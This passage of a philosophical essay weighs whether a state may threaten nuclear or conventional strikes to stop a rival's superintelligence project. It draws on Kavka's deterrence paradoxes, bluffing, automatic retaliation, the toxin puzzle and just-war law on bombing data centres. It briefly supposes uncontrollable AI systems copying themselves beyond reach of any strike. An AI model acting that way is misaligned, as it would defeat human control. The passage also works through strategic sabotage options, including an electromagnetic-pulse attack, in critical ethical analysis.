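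The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because if the sacrifice is justified he has kept his integrity. Kavka replies that a person can lose virtue without doing wrong, if she justifiably starts a process that later makes her worse. This answers Nagel, but deliberately making oneself worse is dangerous. A president who had taught herself to care little about the people of Shanghai would take the same attitude into every other decision, including whether an ambiguous Chinese project had broken the prohibition. Kavka concedes in a footnote that forming the intention can create risks of other evil acts, and he limits his conclusion to cases where all these risks together are small.

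### Intentions that have effects of their own

Kavka thinks the paradoxes arise because people normally judge an intention by the act intended. That is usually sensible, since most intentions matter only because they lead to acts. But a deterrent intention can also change what other people do, even if the act never happens. He calls such effects autonomous. If the president's intention works, China stops and she never has an occasion to fire. The Wrongful Intentions Principle leaves out this effect, although it was her whole reason for forming the intention.

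In his 1987 book, Kavka imagines that someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very sick for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once the money arrives in the morning, you have no reason to drink. Kavka used the example against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is rational to carry it out.

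In 1978 Kavka saw no entirely satisfactory way out of the paradoxes. By 1987 he had decided that the Wrongful Intentions Principle should not apply to intentions whose good autonomous effects outweigh the expected harm of carrying them out. He still thought there was something wrong with such an intention and with the character of anyone who had it, but he denied that this made it wrong to form the intention. He also left open whether nuclear deterrence was a Special Deterrent Situation, because nobody knew whether a less murderous policy would deter as reliably.

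In *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a Polish article on nuclear deterrence, Martyna Pustoszkin tries to keep the principle and still escape the paradox. She distinguishes the intention to deter, which is good because deterring an attack is good, from the intention to retaliate, which is bad because retaliating is bad. A leader can prepare to retaliate and look ready to do it without having finally decided. But she accepts that a leader who intends from the start to retaliate is neither moral nor rational. Her solution therefore helps only an undecided leader, and the leader in Kavka's problem must really intend to retaliate because nothing less will deter.

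Kavka's argument does show that the effects of an intention matter in deciding whether to form it. Whether those effects are enough to justify forming one in the case of AI depends largely on the facts.

### Is building superintelligence an unjust offence?

In Kavka's case, the rival would be attacking Nation N, whereas a Chinese laboratory that trained a superintelligence might mean no harm and might believe the system safe. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could consider building superintelligence an act of war. That is plausible if the builder is trying to dominate everyone else, but much less so if it wants to cure diseases and has misjudged the danger.

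However, an act can be unjust to its victims even if the person who does it is not to blame. Kavka seems to allow for this, since he mentions that retaliation might be wrong because the wrongdoer is insane, yet still describes the insane person's act as an offence that unjustly harms someone. A sincere builder who exposed everyone on Earth to a serious risk of death without their consent would wrong them too. They could reasonably object to the risk even if he meant them no harm.

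The builder's good faith still matters. The philosopher James Sterba argued against deterrence by comparing it to a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. Kavka replied by changing the story so that you had stolen the money from the gunman, who needs it for an emergency operation to save his child's life. It is then no longer clear that it would be wrong for him to form the intention to shoot. The AI case is closer to one in which you sincerely believe the money is yours. The child's life is still at stake, but the gunman is now threatening someone who is mistaken rather than someone who is a thief.

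The threatening state might also be building superintelligence itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the Trump administration as determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. A government with that policy could hardly call China's project an unjust risk to humanity while taking the same risk itself. Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium avoids this objection because it would also bind the states enforcing it.

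### Would a catastrophe really follow?

Nation N's leaders know what a nuclear attack does to a city, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. A president who threatened Shanghai would be relying on a theory about what would happen after AI development passed a certain point. If China's system would have been harmless, she was not in a Special Deterrent Situation on the strictest reading of Kavka's definition, even if her fears were reasonable.

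A defender of the threat could say that the offence is exposing people to the risk, whether or not disaster follows. This is a fair amendment, since it is wrong to play Russian roulette with a stranger even if the chamber turns out to be empty. The president's belief would then be correct if the risk was as large as she thought, but she would still need good grounds for her estimate.

Those grounds are weak at present. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, but they describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. They also acknowledge serious doubts about whether AI systems that improve AI could cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much. If capability rose slowly, a government would have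 more time to notice trouble and less reason to make an extreme threat.

The fear might instead be that China would control its superintelligence and dominate other countries. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, China might become very powerful and still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. An American president would then find it harder to claim that China would dominate other countries, or that preventing this justified intending to destroy a city.

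The president could not easily check her belief afterwards. If China gave way, nobody would find out what its system would have done.

### Would the threat be necessary, and would it work?

Kavka requires that the intention to retaliate probably be necessary to prevent the offence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to work on safety and avoid provoking a race. If they are right, the president has other options to try before making a nuclear threat. Such a threat might even persuade the Chinese government that superintelligence was worth having after all.

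If China did want to race, fear of catastrophe might not stop it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failed system ruins both, so neither player gains safety by letting the other go first. The harm from a catastrophe is the same whether a player acts now or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan concludes that making the catastrophe larger does not restrain either player once the race is under way. He contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

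Nuclear retaliation differs from a shared catastrophe because it would fall mainly on the builder's own people. Tan finds that penalizing the player who deploys an unsafe system can restore caution, which gives some support to the idea that a threat could work. In his model, though, the penalty must be at least twice the loss from the catastrophe, and no nuclear threat could be that large if the catastrophe is extinction. He accepts that nobody could enforce a penalty after an existential disaster but maintains that it would still deter beforehand. It is hard to believe that it would deter a builder who expects either to win outright or to die along with the people threatening him.

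Such a builder might be wrong about winning outright. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks states could probably protect their nuclear systems well enough to retaliate even if a rival were ahead in AI. The president could then still carry out her threat after China succeeded. But China would also be less able to dominate the United States, so she would have less reason to make the threat.

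A nuclear threat also has to be believable. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, observes that a threat is not credible if the opponent knows that one would have no reason to carry it out. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence can slow AI development without escalation only if the states involved share some basic beliefs. They are discussing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but the point applies more strongly to a threat against a city. A builder who thinks the project is safe may not share the necessary beliefs.

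Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review of AI deterrence, has roughly estimated the odds in a similar case, in which China threatens the United States. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, which makes the combined chance about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements about a campaign that would probably begin with cyberattacks rather than a nuclear ultimatum. Even so, a 60 per cent chance that serious sabotage would make the United States back down is well short of "very likely".

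Delaney notes that a country could advance in small steps and never cross an obvious line, and that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. But he also argues that an ambiguous threat can still deter, and that a state can prove it is serious by escalating gradually. Gradual escalation helps a state that threatens sabotage more than one that threatens to destroy a city, because a state can carry out a little sabotage to show that it means to do more.

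### Three timings

Whether there are conclusive reasons against an attack depends partly on when it would happen.

An attack before the system is complete may still prevent it. MIRI says the main assumption behind Yudkowsky's airstrikes is that there is a level of progress that other states could detect and interrupt in time. If that is true and the strike would kill few people in proportion to the danger, there may be no conclusive reason against it, in which case no paradox arises. The same could be true of a nuclear strike on an isolated facility.

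Some disabling strikes would still be wrong. Delaney's list of ways China might stop American AI includes nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the continent and cut power to hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres. A government that wanted to threaten such an attack, or a conventional strike likely to start a nuclear war, would need Kavka's argument or something like it, because it would be threatening to do wrong. The same is true of a government that threatened to bomb Shanghai while training was still under way, since the bombing might frighten China into stopping, but only by killing the city's residents.

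If an uncontrollable system already exists, an attack is retaliation, though it might still do some good. If the system is running in a single known place, destroying the machines could save everyone, and that attack might be right. But Rendall and colleagues mention that AI systems could copy themselves. An attack on one data centre would achieve little once copies were running elsewhere, and destroying Shanghai would achieve nothing.

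Even if the residents of Shanghai would soon be dead anyway, the president would be taking whatever time they had left. She might also be wrong that humanity was finished, in which case she would have killed millions of people who could have survived. Her reasons against retaliating are as strong as those of nation N's leaders, who would also be killing people after losing nearly everything they meant to protect.

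Now suppose that the system has proved harmless. If the president destroyed Shanghai, she would be killing millions of people because their government had once taken a terrible gamble that put everyone in danger. She might argue that she had to discourage other countries from taking the same gamble, which is a better reason than nation N's leaders would have, because there would still be a world to protect. Pustoszkin discusses the similar suggestion that a state might rightly retaliate to remove an aggressor who would later endanger other countries, and notes that there would then be no paradox. But the residents of Shanghai are not the aggressor, and killing them as a warning to others would still be mass murder. If another country started a dangerous project, the president could consider a disabling strike on that project instead.

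A system that caused no AI catastrophe could still help China dominate other countries. An attack on the machines running it might then do some good. An attack on Shanghai could help only if it terrified China into giving up its power. The president would again be killing the residents to influence their government.

The case in which the system proves harmless creates a serious problem for the threat, because a builder who sincerely believes his system is safe expects that outcome. To deter him, the president must convince him that she would destroy Shanghai even after seeing that he was right. He has good reason to doubt that she would, since retaliation would be hardest to defend in that case.

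The president might not know which of these situations she was in. The forum post *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people can recognise the point at which AI gives its owner total power only after that point has passed. If that is right, a president who meant to stop an unfinished project might fire after it was complete, or destroy a project that was never going to be dangerous.

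### How likely is it that the state would carry out the threat?

Kavka's moral assumption allows only a small risk of an inherently evil act. In a Special Deterrent Situation, the risk is small because the threat will very likely work. But if China is likely to defy the threat, a president who really means it is likely to destroy Shanghai.

Delaney's estimate leaves a 40 per cent chance of defiance. The estimate was not for this threat, but suppose the same figure applied and there were a 90 per cent chance that the president would carry out the threat if defied. The chance that she would destroy the city would then be 36 per cent. If the chance of defiance were only 10 per cent and the chance that she would fire were 50 per cent, it would still be 5 per cent. For a city of 20 million people, that is one million expected deaths. Kavka never says how small a risk must be, but it is hard to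 see how a one-in-twenty chance of murdering 20 million people could be small enough.

The president can reduce the risk by being less willing to fire. But the less willing she is, the less she can claim to intend to fire, and Kavka's argument is meant for cases where only a real intention will deter.

The threat would also have to keep working for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. If the chance of defiance were 2 per cent a year, the chance of someone defying it within 20 years would be about a third. Cold War deterrence had the same problem, but the superpowers were mostly watching each other. If computing became cheaper and the methods spread, many more governments might be able to start a superintelligence project.

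Lackey thought a state must be "nearly certain" of success before it could justify a nuclear threat. Kavka answered that the acceptable risk also depends on how terrible the offence is, so less than near certainty might be enough. A defender of the AI threat could say that extinction is so terrible that even a large risk of destroying Shanghai is worth taking. But they would then be giving up the limit Kavka added for absolutists, and would have to argue that a good enough cause can justify a serious risk of mass murder.

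Kavka's limit is easier to satisfy for a disabling strike on an isolated facility, because the attackers would not be trying to kill innocent people. They might still kill too many, and the strike would then be wrong, but it would not be the kind of deliberate killing that absolutists forbid. But an alliance that bombed a Russian data centre could stay within the limit only if it was very unlikely to respond to a Russian nuclear attack by destroying Russian cities.

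## Bluffing, automatic retaliation and binding commitments

A government that accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle may still want its rivals to fear it. It could pretend that it intends to retaliate, avoid deciding whether it would, or hand the decision to somebody else or to a machine. It could also deny that retaliation would be wrong, arguing that anyone who had good reason to make a vow has good reason to keep it.

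### Bluffing

A president is bluffing if she announces that she will destroy Shanghai if China completes a superintelligence, but has secretly decided never to do it. She is lying, but she does not intend a massacre, and she does not risk committing one as long as her resolve holds. Dworkin accepts bluffing but rejects sincere deterrence.

A bluff works only if the rival believes it. Kavka thought a bluff was likely to fail if the defender was a poor liar or had to make decisions as a group, or if the rival was shrewd and knew the defender well. Modern governments make most decisions as a group, and their main rivals study them closely.

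The president does not launch the missiles herself, which creates a further difficulty. McMahan points out that her orders would pass down a long chain of command, and that a rival would soon find out if everybody in it were bluffing. The armed forces therefore choose these officers partly for their willingness to obey, and train them to fire on command. The officers must really intend to destroy the city if the order comes, so the president avoids the wrongful intention herself only by relying on it in other people. Kavka similarly argues that when leaders secretly decide to spare enemy cities, their missile crews, who don't know about the decision, remain in what he calls "nuclear sin".

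Bluffing poses an additional problem in a democracy because, as McMahan said, a politician cannot run for office on a pledge to bluff. Voters who support the deterrent are authorising their leaders to intend retaliation, and they have no right to assume that the leaders secretly don't. McMahan also thought this assumption naive, because President Truman, whom he considered in some ways more morally sensitive than Reagan, had destroyed two Japanese cities under far less provocation than a nuclear attack on the United States.

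### Leaving the question open

The president could instead keep her missiles and her war plans and put off deciding whether she would ever use them against Shanghai. Dworkin calls a version of this policy "mere possession". He adds that the state would have to make clear that it had no definite plans, or other countries would take its silence as a threat. He still finds the policy problematic, because it leaves open the possibility that the state will fire.

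Kavka raises two objections. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation may deter a cautious government, but deterrence also has to work against a reckless one, and a democracy might not recognise a reckless leader in time. The Western democracies took years to understand Hitler. Kavka also doubts that undecided leaders have better values than resolute ones, since undecided leaders who would fire when the moment came deserve little credit for not having decided beforehand.

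His first objection is especially serious for AI. A government that thought its system was safe and expected it to bring enormous power might well accept a small chance of losing a city. Indecision would work best against governments that were already inclined to stop.

### Would a bluff about AI be easier to keep?

Bluffing about retaliation for a nuclear attack takes little pretence. The American philosopher David Lewis argued in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that a country with a large nuclear arsenal easily frightens its enemy, because the enemy cannot know what the country intends or be sure that it would not do something worse when angry.

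Completing an AI system would not provoke the same anger as destroying American cities, and perhaps nobody would have died. Since China would have little reason to expect a furious response, the president would have to state her threat explicitly. She would have to define the forbidden system, defend the policy in Congress and reassure her allies, and at each step someone might notice that she was bluffing.

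China could also test the president by improving its AI in small steps. If she did nothing each time, China would have good evidence that she was bluffing. Other governments might then begin to doubt her promises to defend her allies with nuclear weapons, and she might come under pressure to fire after all to keep those promises credible.

A bluff might also become a real threat under a later president, since even McMahan's lone leader can be sure only of his own actions while in office.

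The AI bluff would be easier in two respects. The missiles and their crews already exist to deter nuclear attack, so the president would not need to train anyone new to fire on cities, though the crews might have to be willing to do it for a new reason. She could also be more confident of her own restraint, because she would be deciding in an undamaged country with time to think. But the Chinese government could expect the same restraint, which would make the bluff less believable.

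I think the AI bluff would be harder to maintain. Even a perfect bluff would be dangerous. The Chinese government might believe it and attack first, so the president could start a nuclear war even if she was certain that she would never destroy Shanghai.

A state has less need to bluff about a disabling strike, since it can sincerely threaten any strike that would be right to carry out. But an alliance that sincerely threatened to bomb a Russian data centre might want to bluff about how it would respond to a Russian nuclear attack. It could privately resolve never to destroy Russian cities in return, and let Moscow believe otherwise. It would then face McMahan's objection about the officers.

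### Handing the decision to someone else

A defender whose threats nobody believes can hand control of the punishment to what Kavka calls a retaliation agent. His examples are people known to be eager to punish the offence, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, who may be willing to do what she now finds unthinkable. Kavka thought a good leader might have a duty to try to corrupt herself in this last way.

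People eager to retaliate would not be hard to find after a nuclear attack. Lewis thought some vengefulness was inseparable from love of one's country, and he refused to despise people for it. But he could not excuse vengeance against the Soviet population, which mostly feared its own rulers, because he saw those people as the enemy's victims.

After an AI system is completed there might be nothing to avenge, so the president would have to appoint a fanatic willing to destroy Shanghai. She would still be guilty, because she would be choosing him for that willingness, and McMahan suggests that it is also wrong to cause another person to do wrong or to intend it. The fanatic would also control nuclear weapons in every other crisis.

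Automatic retaliation seems morally cleaner because a machine has no intentions. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that would destroy the earth if nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Dworkin considers a milder version that would fire American missiles at the attacker's homeland. Such a machine makes an attack less likely because attackers can't hope that the president will lose her nerve, but it also means that nobody can call off the retaliation if an attack comes anyway.

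Lackey argues that if it would be wrong to destroy a city, it is wrong to build a device that will certainly do so in circumstances that might arise. He considers building the device morally the same as forming the intention. Kavka allows that this may be so but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the builder intends to prevent an offence, and at most intends to risk starting a physical process that ends in killing, so building the device is wrong only if that risk is unjustified. Dworkin agrees that Lackey begs the question against Kavka, but still condemns the device because it protects its owner by endangering civilians.

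Kavka replies to Dworkin with another example. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window, even though it might injure people in the street. This seems right, but throwing out the dynamite would protect you just as well if the street were empty, whereas the president's machine works only by endangering the people of Shanghai.

I think automating retaliation only makes the wrong happen earlier, when the machine is built. If a man wires a bomb to kill his neighbour's children the next time the neighbour insults him, and the bomb goes off, he has murdered them, even if he was asleep at the time and had come to regret setting it. A president who builds an automatic retaliator has likewise decided who will die and in what circumstances. In one way this is worse than intending to retaliate, because she could have abandoned an intention.

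An automatic retaliation machine solves one of Kavka's problems. A good president cannot simply decide to be willing to destroy Shanghai, but she can build a machine without becoming any crueller, because all her reasons for building it concern prevention. Someone who already accepts Kavka's case for the threat might therefore prefer the machine, but someone who thinks it wrong to plan the killing at all would still object to it.

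The machine would also be a very bad way to enforce a ban on superintelligence. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, but none can detect that a computer system far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The machine would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a data centre's electricity use, which a harmless project might also show. If a person checked the evidence first, the retaliation would no longer be automatic. The machine would destroy Shanghai even if China's system turned out to be safe.

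### Gauthier and the failed vow

Suppose instead that the president set up no automatic retaliation but sincerely vowed to destroy Shanghai if China completed a superintelligence. China has now completed one. Copies are running in many countries, and no attack can shut them down. Destroying Shanghai would save no one, now or later. Her advisers ask whether she will keep her vow.

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational, so is carrying it out, even when retaliating does more harm than good by the agent's own standards, because he judged the act as part of the policy.

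Dworkin gives an everyday example of the kind of commitment Gauthier had in mind. You would sell something for $100 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $150. He offers $110. Your best chance of getting $125 may be to commit yourself irrevocably to refusing anything less. If he still won't raise his offer, you lose a sale that would have left you better off. But people who can make such commitments will often do better than people who can't.

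Gauthier's conclusion applies only if the president's policy was rational when she adopted it. She must have had good reason to expect better results from her vow than from any alternative, including bluffing, after allowing for the chance that she would have to keep it. She may reconsider if she finds she misjudged the odds when she made the vow, or if her values have changed. But Dworkin points out that the failure of the threat is not by itself a reason to reconsider, because she always knew it might fail. Brams and Kilgour, who analyse deterrence using game theory, think Gauthier's reasoning is sensible only if a prior commitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out. The president has no such guarantee, since she can still refuse to fire.

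With human extinction at stake, the requirement about expected results can be surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that the vow reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. With eight billion people in the world, expected deaths would fall from 800 million to 80 million. A 1 per cent chance of killing 20 million people in Shanghai would add at most 200,000 expected deaths. Even if China were certain to respond by killing 300 million Americans, that would add only another three million. If a threat worked this well, Gauthier's 1984 argument would imply that the president should fire. If the vow was likely to fail from the start, or if it greatly increased the danger of war, it was probably irrational and the argument gives her no reason to keep it.

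However, Gauthier's argument is about rationality, and Kavka notes that a rational act can be immoral. A leader who cared nothing for foreigners might rationally take revenge on them, but hardly anyone would call that moral. To turn it into a moral argument, the president would have to show that she had been entitled to make the vow, as well as likely to benefit from it.

Kavka also rejects the argument itself. Gauthier worried that if retaliation were irrational, the same person would be both rational and irrational. Kavka sees nothing odd in that, as long as the person is rational when she makes herself willing to retaliate and irrational when she retaliates. Gauthier also observed that rational people would do better if retaliation were rational, because they could make more effective threats. Kavka answers that if an eccentric billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some irrational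 trait, it might be rational to acquire the trait, but the trait would still be irrational.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka thought his toxin puzzle settled the matter against Gauthier. If Gauthier were right, and it had been rational to form the intention to drink the toxin, it would also be rational to drink it and be sick for a day, even with the million dollars already in your bank account. Kavka thought it plainly would not be.

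The puzzle is useful because it presents an intention that is beneficial to form but not to carry out, without the complications of an enemy, a threat or killing. The president's vow had the same structure, since any good it could do depended on China believing it beforehand. Now that China has gone ahead, firing cannot achieve that benefit.

The puzzle also suggests that nobody can form an intention just because having it is rewarded. At midnight you already know that you will have no reason to drink. Lewis remarks that muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice is not enough. He thinks an intention is some sort of compound of belief and desire about one's own future actions, so you would have to give yourself a desire to drink that did not fit with anything else you wanted. Kroon argues that a fully rational person can nevertheless form a deterrent intention. He describes a woman who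 knows that a certain injury would make her psychotic and dangerous, and who refuses a cure because the danger deters her enemies from injuring her. Her refusal is perfectly rational, but Kroon admits that she does not intend the psychotic behaviour, so the example does not show that a fully rational person can form a deterrent intention.

A person can get round the difficulty by arranging a separate reason to act, which Dworkin calls a side bet. If you bet a friend your house that you will drink the toxin, you will have an excellent reason to drink it, so you can sincerely intend to. The president could similarly stake her reputation, or the future of her alliances, on destroying Shanghai. This might make it rational for her to fire, but it could not make it right, because the people of Shanghai had no part in her bet, and she gains no right to kill them by arranging to lose something if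 she doesn't.

Gauthier gave up his conclusion about threats in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2013) explains that the 1984 theory covered both threats and assurances, such as a promise to cooperate if the other person does, whereas the 1994 theory covers only assurances. One reason to treat them differently is that someone who keeps a promise to cooperate has usually gained from the other person's trust, while someone who carries out a failed threat has gained nothing by making it. In a passage that Kroon quotes, the later Gauthier says it would not be rational "to execute an apocalyptic threat", even if one had reasonably expected to do best by making it. He also concludes that a rational person who knows this cannot sincerely intend to carry out the threat. He would therefore say that the president should not retaliate, and he would doubt that a rational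 president could have meant her vow.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis concluded that if the vow really was the best way to prevent a disaster, the president was right to make it but would be wrong to carry it out. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the acts it required. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention and retaliating are different acts, done at different times, so one can be right and the other wrong. He admitted the sad possibility that the right act might cause the wrong one.

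Lewis thought that an officer who makes himself ready to retaliate may be protecting his country in the best way possible, but is also prepared to commit a useless massacre. He was content to call such an officer a strange mixture of good and evil, without giving an overall verdict.

This answer seems to me better than Gauthier's. It lets the president admit that her vow had good effects without pretending that those effects would justify destroying a city. But it does not show that the vow was right, and critics such as Kenny would say that Lewis merely assumes it was.

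Lewis doubted that the paradox had anything to do with real nuclear deterrence. He compared it to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. By accepting, you would apparently become both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thought a Christian should reply that the Devil has no power to sell salvation, so the case is bogus.

Lewis thought it equally bogus to imagine a commander who knew, after a nuclear attack, that only vengeance was left. The commander would know roughly where some of the bombs had fallen but very little about what had survived. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war, and it might be the only way to save the country. American officers could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. Lewis thought this limited intention would deter perfectly well, because even a counterattack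 on missile sites would be dreadful. He hoped and believed that the officers actually intended this. He thought anyone who intended more was a needless danger to mankind and should be removed from his post at once.

Kavka and Kenny suspected that there must still be a final threat to answer one all-out attack with another. Lewis replied that nobody under attack could recognise the attack as all-out. Kroon disagrees with Lewis about the history and thinks governments did sometimes rely on threats of massive retaliation, if only as a last resort.

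Lewis's way out works less well in the AI case. The president would have working telephones, an undamaged country and perhaps months to investigate. She might still be unsure whether the Chinese system was dangerous, or whether destroying one data centre would stop it. That uncertainty could make it right to strike the machines, but it would not give her a reason to destroy Shanghai, because nobody could expect to stop an AI system by killing the people who live near it. Lewis's commander, by contrast, could hope to save his country by attacking the enemy's missiles.

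It is also less clear that a limited threat would be enough. If the threat of losing its data centres would stop China, the president's vow to destroy Shanghai was needlessly dangerous, and Lewis would say she should never have made it. If only the threat to Shanghai could stop China, and it was likely to work, she might have been in the paradoxical situation that Lewis thought did not arise in practice. He would tell her not to fire in either case.

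### What the other authors would have her do

Kavka would also tell the president not to retaliate, because retaliation is wrong by definition in a Special Deterrent Situation. But if she had corrupted herself to make the vow, she might no longer be willing to listen.

McMahan would also say that she should spare the city, and that she should not have risked destroying it unless the alternative was far worse. Kenny and Grisez would say that she should have given up the intention long ago, whatever the alternative.

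Dworkin reaches the same verdict with an argument similar to Gauthier's. He agrees that the right to threaten an act can sometimes give one the right to carry it out. If a state may fine drunk drivers to help pay for other people's accidents, and has warned them that it will, it needs no further moral reason to collect the money. But the drivers were at fault and could have avoided the fine by staying sober, whereas the people of Shanghai could not have stopped their government. Since the president was never entitled to threaten them, her vow does not permit her to kill them.

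So only Gauthier's 1984 position implies that the president should fire, and only if her vow was rational when she made it. If she had been bluffing, she would not fire, but she would have to explain the bluff to her allies. If she had built a machine to retaliate automatically, it would already have destroyed Shanghai, so no advice could change the outcome.

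## Just-war limits on threatening civilians

Whether a threat is wrong often depends on whether carrying it out would be wrong. Just-war theory gives the most detailed account of which attacks are wrong, and it treats an attack on a data centre very differently from an attack on the city next to it.

### One data centre and three attacks

In a hypothetical case, a large data centre sits on the edge of a Chinese city of four million people. Three hundred people work there during the day and forty at night. Its owner is training a system that may become superintelligent. An American president could threaten to hit the building with cruise missiles, to hit it with a nuclear warhead, or to destroy the city if the training succeeds.

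Just-war theorists use the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed for acts with both good and bad results, to judge attacks that would kill noncombatants. Under this doctrine, such an attack may be permissible if it is not wrong in itself, the attacker intends only the good result, the deaths are not the means to it, and the good is great enough to justify them. The principle of discrimination can therefore forbid intentional attacks on noncombatants without forbidding every attack in which some of them die.

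The cruise missiles might meet all of these conditions. The president wants to destroy the machines, and she would be just as satisfied if the building were empty. But the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that double effect is too lenient, because it is easy not to want the deaths one causes. He thought attackers must also try to reduce those deaths, even if this puts them at some disadvantage. The president would at least have to strike at night. She might also have to warn the staff, although a warning would give the company time to copy its work to another site.

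Suppose the nuclear warhead would kill 150,000 people in the nearby districts. McMahan describes a disagreement over a similar case, in which an army uses small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and kills many civilians nearby. *The Church and the Bomb* (1982), a Church of England report, argued that these deaths are not incidental, because anyone who chooses such a weapon is aiming at them. Others replied that the army would achieve its aims just as well if no civilians were there. Whether the aims could be achieved without the deaths seems the better test of intention, and by that test the president does not intend the 150,000 deaths.

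She would still have to show that they were proportionate. If cruise missiles could destroy the same building, the extra deaths would achieve nothing.

Destroying the city, by contrast, breaks the rule of discrimination, since an empty city would be useless to the president.

Proportionality is a weak limit when the harm to be prevented is human extinction. McMahan's version of the rule takes probabilities into account. With eight billion people alive, a strike that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average, about five times as many as the warhead would kill. Almost any disabling strike could satisfy this rule, as long as nothing less destructive would work.

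The danger of escalation can reverse the result. If the cruise missiles carried a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, they would cause five million deaths on average. To save more lives than that in a world of 8 billion people, they would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. Nobody can estimate the effect of one airstrike that precisely, so a frightened president could convince herself of almost any estimate.

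If she feared only that China would dominate other countries, the calculation would be even less clear. McMahan points out that there may be no precise way to compare the lives of some people with the liberty of others.

### How lawyers judged the attacks of 2026

The law of armed conflict has its own versions of these rules, and lawyers had to apply them to data centres in 2026. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf that March, explains that Iran started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them. The rules then bound both sides, regardless of who was in the right. They would also apply to an American strike.

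Under the usual legal test, an attacker may target a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must presume the building is civilian. Just Security found no public evidence that any country's armed forces were using the Amazon centres. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify what the centres did for the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that before striking.

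Just Security did not reach a final verdict because too few facts were public. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) judged that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. A few days later, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Moffet and Travers thought there was too little information to judge those attacks.

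Ukraine's October strikes on the Russian company Yandex raised the same issues. President Zelensky presented them as a response in kind to Russian attacks, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). But the test is what a building is used for, which an enemy's earlier attacks do not change. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a Politico report, gives another purpose for the strikes, disrupting military planning and communications. It cites a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who thought the strikes probably broke the law. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, said that storing military intelligence or running military AI could make a data centre a lawful target, but hosting propaganda bots would not.

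Lawyers also disagree about which civilian harm an attacker must count when a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians. Just Security describes an American and Israeli view on which the whole building becomes a target, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and deaths elsewhere, for instance if a hospital loses a vital service, but need not consider inconvenience. Such effects can be hard to foresee. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto and Oxford universities, reports that the Yandex outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets and even glucose monitors.

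The legal test is a poor fit for AI. A system might count as a contribution to military action if its owner means to use it for military domination. But a company that hopes to cure diseases contributes nothing to military action, no matter how dangerous its system would be if the company accidentally lost control of it. The law therefore gives the president the least support for acting against the kind of project Yudkowsky fears most, where the builder means no harm.

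According to Just Security, a data centre that trained a military AI system in the past is a lawful target only if attacking it could disrupt some present or planned military use. If the Chinese company had finished training and moved the system elsewhere, the president would have no lawful reason to bomb the original data centre.

She also could not bomb Chinese data centres in general to make Beijing give up on superintelligence. The American law professor Michael Schmitt holds that an attacker must judge each target separately, according to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*. He also denies that economic damage, psychological effects or general pressure to stop fighting count as military advantages.

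The side building the AI also has duties. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. A government that put its most dangerous AI project beside a city would share the blame if residents died in a strike, but the president would still have to count their deaths.

### Who may be attacked?

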